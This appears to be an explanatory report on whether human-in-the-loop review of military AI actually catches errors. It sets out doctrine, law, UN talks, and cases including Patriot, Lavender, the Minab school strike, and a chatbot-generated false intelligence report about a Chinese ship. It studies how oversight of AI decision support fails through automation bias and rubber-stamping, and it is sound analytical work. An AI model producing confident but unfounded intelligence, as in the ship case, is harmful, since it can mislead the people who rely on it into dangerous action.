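# Human-in-the-loop oversight of military AI, and whether the belief in human control weakens scrutiny

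## What is a human in the loop supposed to guarantee in military decisions?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval a machine needs before it can take a given action. Engineers used the expression decades before generals did. A review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965 already divided control systems into those with and without a human in the loop. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use the phrase mainly to answer public worry that software will come to decide whom to kill. In 2021 the Pentagon told reporters that its rules of engagement for small drones still required a human in the loop, and the head of the CIA's AI office has described her agency's approach in the same words. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, collects these and similar statements in *The End of the Loop* and wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrase.

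His main complaint is that the phrase describes a person's position relative to a machine, but not whether that person could tell when the machine is wrong. The public reassurance depends on that ability. How far it is warranted depends on where the person is in a long chain of decisions and what they can see from there.

### One target, from sensor to strike

US doctrine describes targeting as a six-step cycle, which DiNapoli summarises. A commander sets objectives, staff develop targets that would serve them, and other staff work out which weapons or other means could produce the desired effect. The commander then decides, the force carries out the decision, and staff assess the result. Targets that appear without warning go through a compressed version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

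Suppose an armed force is looking for weapons stores in a town. It starts with drone video, intercepted calls, phone movements and old reports, most of which no person looks at. Software combines these sources, labels objects and picks out patterns that resemble known weapons stores. People influenced this stage earlier, when engineers chose the training data and officers decided how strong a match had to be to count. They could see test results when they made those choices, but not this town.

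In the next step, nomination, the software puts one building on a list of proposed targets, with coordinates, some of the material that produced the match, and perhaps a score. An analyst reviews the proposal. She sees the building, the attached images and reports, and the underlying data if she has the time and access to open it. She usually does not see the material that the software ranked too low to attach, which may include the intercepted call suggesting that the building is a bakery. She is still the person in the chain best placed to catch a factual mistake, because almost everyone after her works from a summary.

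A legal adviser takes the file and asks whether the building is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether a different weapon or time would reduce it. The answers depend on the facts in the file. If it describes a bakery as a weapons store, the strike can be unlawful in its effect even if the legal reasoning is faultless. The commander sees even less detail than the adviser. He has a line on a list, an estimate of civilian casualties, and the lawyer's opinion, but he also knows things that the analyst may not, such as what else the operation needs and what his government will tolerate. The pilot or drone operator comes last and has coordinates and possibly a live picture. She may notice children at the door, but she cannot judge why the building is on the list.

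The analyst in this example is a reviewer, who checks the machine's output directly. The commander is a decision-maker, who acts on output the reviewer has approved. Both give approval, so an official statement that "a human approved the strike" could refer to either.

Software can already carry out several consecutive steps in a targeting decision. At a US Army demonstration in 2020, a ground station named TITAN compiled and enriched data from various sources. A program named Prometheus used TITAN's output to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and another, FIRESTORM, matched the targets with weapons. Whoever approves the final match sees the output of a program that relied on another program's output, and an earlier error can look exactly like a correct finding. The assessment after a strike may not expose the error either. Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop*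 that reports of a strike's effects may come back through the same data systems that informed the decision, so commanders infer the outcome without observing it.

An intelligence report goes through similar steps. Software transcribes and translates intercepts, flags names and drafts a summary. An analyst edits the draft and attaches a level of confidence, a senior colleague checks it, and a minister or general reads a page. Provenance, the record of where information came from and what people or machines did to it, is most easily lost in this process. Without it, the minister cannot distinguish a sentence that the analyst checked against the original recording from one that she skimmed. That matters for the minister's evidence threshold, the amount and quality of information a person requires before acting. An intelligence report also has no single moment of approval comparable to the order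 to fire. Later reports cite it, and a mistake can seem more credible with each citation.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes this as a veto with a time limit. With the human out of the loop, the system finds and attacks targets with no human involvement. A drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently carried no antenna for contact with an operator, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

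Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process is being described. DiNapoli illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. A driver who switches the system on and holds the wheel is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. His military example is C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, which formally puts him in the loop, but he has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise what the weapon does next. Some critics class that arrangement as out of the loop.

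American officials have moved along this scale. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the forces had to move away from humans in the loop and towards humans on the loop to keep up with events. In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it was possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

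Most military AI is decision-support software rather than weapons. It sorts data, proposes targets or drafts assessments, and leaves the formal decision to people. Bode divides its uses into describing a situation, predicting what may come next and recommending what to do. Armed forces want it because their staff cannot read all the data that sensors now produce, and because some forces, including the British and Japanese, struggle to recruit.

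A decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition. The software cannot fire anything, so a person must act before its proposal has any effect. The phrase applies whether that person spent a day on the proposal or two seconds, and, as DiNapoli puts it, whether they were awake or asleep at the switch. "There is a human in the loop" is therefore true of every target-nomination program ever built, careful or reckless, and someone who hears it learns only that the program is decision support.

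A person reviewing the system's proposal can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available contrary evidence. It can also occur when the machine fails to flag something. If the software has not marked a vehicle as an ambulance, for example, a reviewer may stop looking for the red cross. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as a person's or better. Calibrated reliance avoids both errors and means following the system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong.

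Calibrated reliance can require a person not to intervene. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle for leaving the deck better than the pilot can, so the Navy instructs pilots in its manual to try to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. A pilot who took the stick to show that a human was in charge would make a crash more likely. Kahn concludes that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security if nobody has worked out what the person adds. However, reliance is easier to justify for carrier launches because they present nearly the same problem every time and the Navy knows how well the computer solves it. Nobody has that sort of record for a program that picks out buildings in a new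 war.

### What the person is there to provide

People who insist on a human decision want different things from it. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed nine roles that a human can fill in an automated process, and DiNapoli reproduces their list. The roles include correcting errors, slowing the process down and preserving jobs, and a person who fills any one of them counts as a human in the loop. Arguments about the use of force mostly concern five functions.

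One function of the human reviewer is to catch errors, such as a bakery mistaken for a military target. This requires information that does not come from the system under review, time to consult it, and the power to stop the process. This is the only function that experimenters can measure fairly directly, by planting mistakes and counting how many the reviewers find.

*Legal judgment.* The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Applying the second rule means comparing two things with no common unit, and lawyers generally treat the comparison as a judgment that a person must make and be able to defend. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, argued that, under the law, the human at the end of the chain is expected to make the last assessment. By the account above,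 that person often has the least information about the target.

A human in the loop is supposed to provide moral judgment, because an attack may be lawful and still be wrong. Some people believe a person should face the decision whatever the quality of the result. Kathleen Lawand, then head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said that decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans. Even a machine that never made a mistake would not meet this demand. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that a decision to kill is legitimate only if the person making it is trained and well informed and has enough time to deliberate.

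*Accountability* means that somebody must answer for the result. This is the easiest of the five guarantees to obtain, since it requires only a signature, but the person who signs can have had little control. DiNapoli cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker near Singapore, in which ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, and one news investigation reported that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequence.

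A human in the loop is supposed to guarantee restraint. A person can hesitate, ask for another hour of observation, or decline a lawful strike on a correctly identified target because it would do more harm than good. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment, starting from a long firefight his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. Restraint takes time, but armed forces buy AI to act faster. Annett and Giordano describe operators who keep the authority to decide but lose the time to reflect as operations speed up.

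In practice, a person can perform one of these functions without the others. An officer who signs every nomination unread provides accountability but none of the rest. When a drone operator breaks off a strike because children appear, she exercises restraint but does not correct the mistaken file that the strike was based on. A promise of human control therefore needs to specify which function the human is meant to perform, and official promises seldom do.

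Campaigners and scholars have proposed "meaningful human control" as a stronger standard than "a human in the loop." It requires that people have enough information, time and authority to shape a use of force and answer for it. The term entered the international debate in 2014 through a paper by the British group Article 36, which argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not control the weapon. Such a person provides only nominal oversight, meaning human approval that exists on paper but has little chance of catching an error.

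States have never agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals:

| Proposed by | What meaningful human control requires |
|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area; active thought and time to deliberate; a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly |
| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to ensure lawfulness; a tested weapon and trained operators |
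| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely judgment and the possibility of intervening; accountability |
| ICRC, 2017 | Predictability; supervision and the ability to intervene; limits on tasks, targets, place and time; an operator who understands the system and its surroundings |

His own, shorter version holds that control is generally meaningful if a human keeps the ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes. He leaves out the ability to intervene, which three of the four proposals include, because many states already use defensive weapons that would fail that requirement. He requires understanding because otherwise an analyst who types her requirements into a program and receives a list of ten targets would count as controlling the list. All five versions describe conditions under which a person should be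 able to exercise control, but none includes a check on whether the person does.

### What the rules require

The oldest and broadest of the relevant rules is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own military manual also requires feasible precautions. Since the duty falls on the planners, it applies whether an informer or a program nominated the target. However, "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so a commander short of time can argue that little was practicable. A failure to verify can be condemned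 under the law after the fact, but no one is legally required to show beforehand that a particular form of review finds mistakes.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons before using them. DiNapoli, drawing on the Army law-of-war specialist Michael Meier, observes that many target-development programs fall outside these reviews because they are not weapons.

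The same gap appears in the main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose present version dates from 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it regulates the design, testing and use of such weapons. The judgment may therefore come earlier, when a commander decides to deploy the weapon in a given place for a given time. These definitions do not support the common reading that a human must approve every strike. Yet Annett and Giordano, who treated the directive as current policy in April 2026, write that it mandates human involvement in all engagements. Kahn regards the wording as a deliberate choice that covers every degree of autonomy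 and leaves people responsible throughout. According to DiNapoli, the words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in Pentagon policy. They do appear in a 2024 White House framework, which barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not govern TITAN, Prometheus or FIRESTORM. DiNapoli concludes that a Pentagon program for nominating targets would have no public rules of its own unless someone built it into a weapon. The directive does require testing of the weapons it covers and training for their operators. This is the closest American policy comes to a standard of performance, but the tests check whether the weapon works as intended, not whether the analyst upstream notices a false nomination. Calls to revise the directive have so far concerned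 other matters. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July for an update to its definitions, arguing that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

American policy in 2026 has mostly aimed to speed up military adoption of AI. The Pentagon's January AI acceleration strategy required the department to remove obstacles to fielding AI and to write "any lawful use" terms into supplier contracts, but it added no test of human review. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A memorandum of 30 September began the Pentagon's move toward an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, 2026).

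At the United Nations, a group of governmental experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. A United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report, which is not binding, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* noted that Washington had sought flexibility over human judgment in particular. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the references cut on the last night of bargaining, which were to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. A reviewer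 would need a system to have the first four properties in order to check it.

The surviving words are also in dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* describes how, during the drafting, the chair moved the clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part restating existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move might suggest a new duty, but Turkey rejected that interpretation. In a second United Nations transcript, it stated that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons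 regulation* (2026). These talks have focused on autonomous weapons, and software that proposes a target for a person to approve has received far less attention.

None of these rules requires proof that the reviewer catches errors. The Protocol requires effort, the directive requires that weapons leave room for judgment, and the UN report affirms that judgment is necessary. An armed force could comply with all three without ever measuring how many false nominations its analysts let through.

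Suppliers can also try to make human control a condition of a contract, as the American company Anthropic did in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The objection to autonomous weapons amounts to a demand for a human in the loop. On its face, it does not cover decision support, where a person always decides. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. A California court struck down one designation in August as retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington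 upheld the other by two votes to one. It ruled that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

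## How did human review perform in real operations?

Four cases have a public record detailed enough to trace how people checked a machine's output. The earliest involves American air-defence crews in 2003, and the latest involves an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026. Official inquiries published findings on the air-defence crews, but most of what is known about the later cases comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

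### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles, and a crew in a control van sees the results as symbols on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three men aboard.

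One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings in 2004. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

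The crew were in the loop in the ordinary sense and ran a check before firing, but the board's findings explain why that check gave little protection. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The query probably failed because the aircraft's transponder had failed. The battery could have tried a second type of code, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms, and it taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

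The board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it. But a crew who believe a missile is seconds from their radar have good reason not to wait, and if the symbol had correctly shown a missile, waiting could have killed them.

Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the Patriot personnel had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt.

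The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole and published a summary in January 2005. It found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited the heavy missile attack Patriot was built to meet, but in Iraq in 2003 Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had misread just one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted its alarms would have been wrong most of the time. The panel also found that the encrypted query used to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more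 control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

The facts are largely undisputed, but the inquiries differ in emphasis. The British board found causes in the battery, the aircraft and the management of the airspace, whereas the American panel concentrated on the system and how people were expected to work with it. In both accounts, the battery crew's only independent evidence about the Tornado was its response to a radio query, and there was more than one possible reason for a lack of response.

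### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a program named Lavender. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza.

The officers described Lavender as a program that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members and looked for people who resembled them. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. That total depended on where officers set the cut-off score, which they said changed over time.

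The sources said that before the war, adding a person to such a list required lengthy checking. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and judged the program right about 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name or asking why the program had chosen it. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the same charge, that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" although the system was known to make errors as much as 10 percent of the time.

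What the officers checked matters at least as much as the 20 seconds they spent, which have drawn most of the attention. They confirmed that the target was male, since the armed groups were assumed to have no women in their ranks. That check catches cases in which Lavender has marked a woman, but not the other mistakes the sources described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of those people would be men, so an officer could have spent 20 minutes on the same check and still approved them.

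The error rate measures the program's accuracy, not the reviewers', and it relies on the judgment of the intelligence staff who checked the sample, who could be wrong themselves. It also does not show what share of the people killed were wrongly identified. If a tenth of 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, but the list recorded suspects, and the published account does not establish how many of them the air force attacked. Checking the list also could not catch errors in the later steps before a strike. According to the sources, a second program alerted officers when a man on the list entered his family home, and strikes sometimes hit the house after he had left.

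The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own directives.

The two accounts conflict on what the program did. Their descriptions of human review may partly concern different things, because the military set out what analysts were required to do, while the officers reported what they did under pressure. An analyst who is ordered to make an independent examination may still not make one. Records of which files each officer opened, and for how long, would do much to settle the matter, but the military has not published any. Six officers with similar accounts are considerably better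 evidence than one, but all six chose to speak to a journalist, and outsiders cannot tell how typical their units were.

Not all of the sources thought the program had made things worse. One told the *Guardian*, which published its own account of the interviews, that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving officer who picks targets himself may be wrong more than one time in ten. That would be a reason to use the machine's list, but it gives no reason to think the 20-second check improved the list.

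### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while the children were in class. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited the provincial governor as saying that the missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began.

Reported death tolls vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the number at 175 or more in March, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) put it at over 170 in May. The Tehran Times article *Do not forget Minab* gives both a total of 168 and a later count of 156 by the Minab prosecutor. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) breaks the 156 down into 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News reporters interviewed teachers,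 parents and rescuers and also arrived at 156 or more, as one of them explained in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). American officials' accounts usually come with a less precise figure of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and the higher totals mostly date from the first months.

Most of what is known about the targeting comes from one Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished internal investigation. They asked not to be named and said they could share only part of what they knew. They described an accumulation of small failures, with no single catastrophic decision.

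The oldest failure was that nobody corrected the record for the school's site, which American intelligence had classified as military years earlier. The land had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. The Pentagon would not comment on that.

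In 2019, almost seven years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and logged remarks about them. The analyst's tool was not connected to MIDB, the database from which the armed forces develop targets, so the people who later approved the target had no way of coming across the remarks. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff looked at the building several times over the years but never updated its entry.

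In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said the order left less time to finalise targets. Centcom planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for targeting and command. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how they served the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The naval arm of the Revolutionary Guards was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

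Imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders were then supposed to review the site. It is not publicly known how long any of them spent on it or which images they opened. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. Even imagery that old might have shown a playground to someone who looked for one.

Two further checks were available. One was target vetting, an optional step in which staff verify the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the opening day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Centcom vetted the Minab target. The other was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less risky ways to attack it. These reviews were optional but had become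 routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams of specialists by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry said that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided to leave the team out of planning. The officials did not claim that a review would have saved the school, and the specialists might have worked from the same bad record.

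Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to warn them if the intelligence on a target was stale or inconsistent, and investigators could not establish where that expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. If the officials are right, this was a case of automation bias, in which personnel took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Maven had not flagged the site, but apparently nobody had set it up to flag such problems. Palantir added that function after the strike.

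#### Did Maven nominate the school?

The *Washington Post* reported in March that the school was on an American target list and that Maven had been used to suggest targets, supply coordinates and rank them. A former senior defence official warned the paper against concluding that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on target lists for years. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) repeats this warning. Bloomberg later described the site going into Maven and coming out as a recommendation, which is compatible with the warning if "nominate" can mean either first listing a site as a target or later recommending it for a strike. People had labelled the site a military facility long before Maven existed in its present form. It is still unclear how much the software contributed to moving the site from an old list to the first day's list,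 and whether a planner without it would have done the same. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reaches a similar conclusion, that nothing published shows that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

Some of those involved blame people rather than AI, including unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the targeting systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the programme that Maven grew out of, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered so much as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism that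 in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

Even if all of that is true, the episode is still relevant to human oversight, because humans in the loop are supposed to catch a bad target wherever the mistake came from. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. They presumably did at Minab, but they based it on a file containing an error that a current satellite photograph or a web search could have exposed.

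#### What the investigations have found

By early March, a preliminary internal review had concluded that the United States was probably responsible, and some Pentagon personnel had known it within hours of the strike. President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran. In May, Cooper linked the strike to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. In July, Trump said nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

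The full inquiry began in March. In September officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then made it known inside the Pentagon that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release, and more than 70 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth with questions about civilian deaths in Iran. As of 27 November, according to ABC Color, the Pentagon had not published its conclusions and Washington had not formally acknowledged the attack. Earlier that week an Iranian court had held the first hearing in a civil case in which relatives of the dead are seeking compensation from the United States.

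The only official body to publish findings is the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September. It concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step, as Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires, to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure was worse than negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It reached the same conclusion about a second American strike that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd. The report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* points out, although prosecutors could eventually use it. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

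The central claims about review at Minab cannot be checked without the Pentagon's report. Journalists and the investigators' colleagues have relayed the investigators' phrase "over-reliance on AI", which could describe anything from an analyst who never opened the imagery to a commander who assumed somebody else had.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A few weeks or months after Minab, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing anonymous sources.

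The incident began when an analyst at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to interpret information about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. It is not known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, but a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

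The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. They treated this report as regular intelligence, and the armed forces began preparing an interception. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

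Shortly before the boarding, officials checked the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN also did not report where the ship was bound. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions, so they have neither confirmed nor denied the account. The remark about a war is one person's estimate. China might have answered a boarding with a protest instead, and outsiders cannot tell which was more likely.

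Keating thinks the episode looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer, though no one has reported what the analyst checked before sending it on. It fits the recipients less well because, as far as the accounts show, they did not know a chatbot was involved. They were trusting a familiar kind of document and a colleague they assumed had done the work, rather than deferring to a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford scholar and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its origins.

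The second use of AI was clerical, but it probably did more damage than that suggests. A page of chatbot output might have made a reader curious. Once the text was in the standard format, it no longer showed where it came from, and every later reader began by assuming that a trained person stood behind it. This was true in the sense that an analyst had read the text and sent it.

However, people also stopped the operation, and this is the only one of the four cases in which somebody is known to have caught the error in time. They seem to have caught it by checking what the report was based on, which the earlier readers had not done. They also had time to check, since a ship at sea can be watched for another hour with little harm, whereas the Patriot crew had about a minute. Nobody has explained why they looked. A rule may have required a second examination before a boarding, which would mean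 the system worked, though late, or one officer may have found the claim odd, which would mean the outcome depended on who was on duty. Officials familiar with the AI tools told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking the tools' output, which makes the second explanation a little more likely. One of CNN's sources, speaking about targeting, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops.

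### How often does review succeed?

The cases show that trained people with formal authority can approve a machine's error, or an old human error that a machine has carried forward, while following procedure. A reviewer can also be right without changing the outcome, like the analyst who spotted the Minab school in 2019. The cases cannot show how often review succeeds, because that would require knowing how many wrong outputs reached reviewers and how many of those they stopped.

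| Case | What people had to review | Errors known to have passed | Errors people are known to have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Unknown number of tracks classed as missiles | Two aircraft shot down | No published count |
| Lavender | Up to 37,000 names, reportedly about 10 percent wrong | No reliable count | No published count |
| Iran, first day | Unknown number of proposals; over 1,000 targets struck | The Minab school, at least | No published count |
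| Chinese ship | One report | The report, at first | The same report, before the boarding |

The Iranian figures are not enough to calculate how often reviewers rejected targets. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and American forces struck more than 1,000. If those were the same targets, reviewers rejected almost none. But both numbers are round, they come from different reports, and some of the targets struck may never have been Maven's suggestions. Planners may also have rejected hundreds of proposals in the weeks before the war. Even a low rejection rate would not establish that reviewers were careless, because careful reviewers would also reject few targets from a good list.

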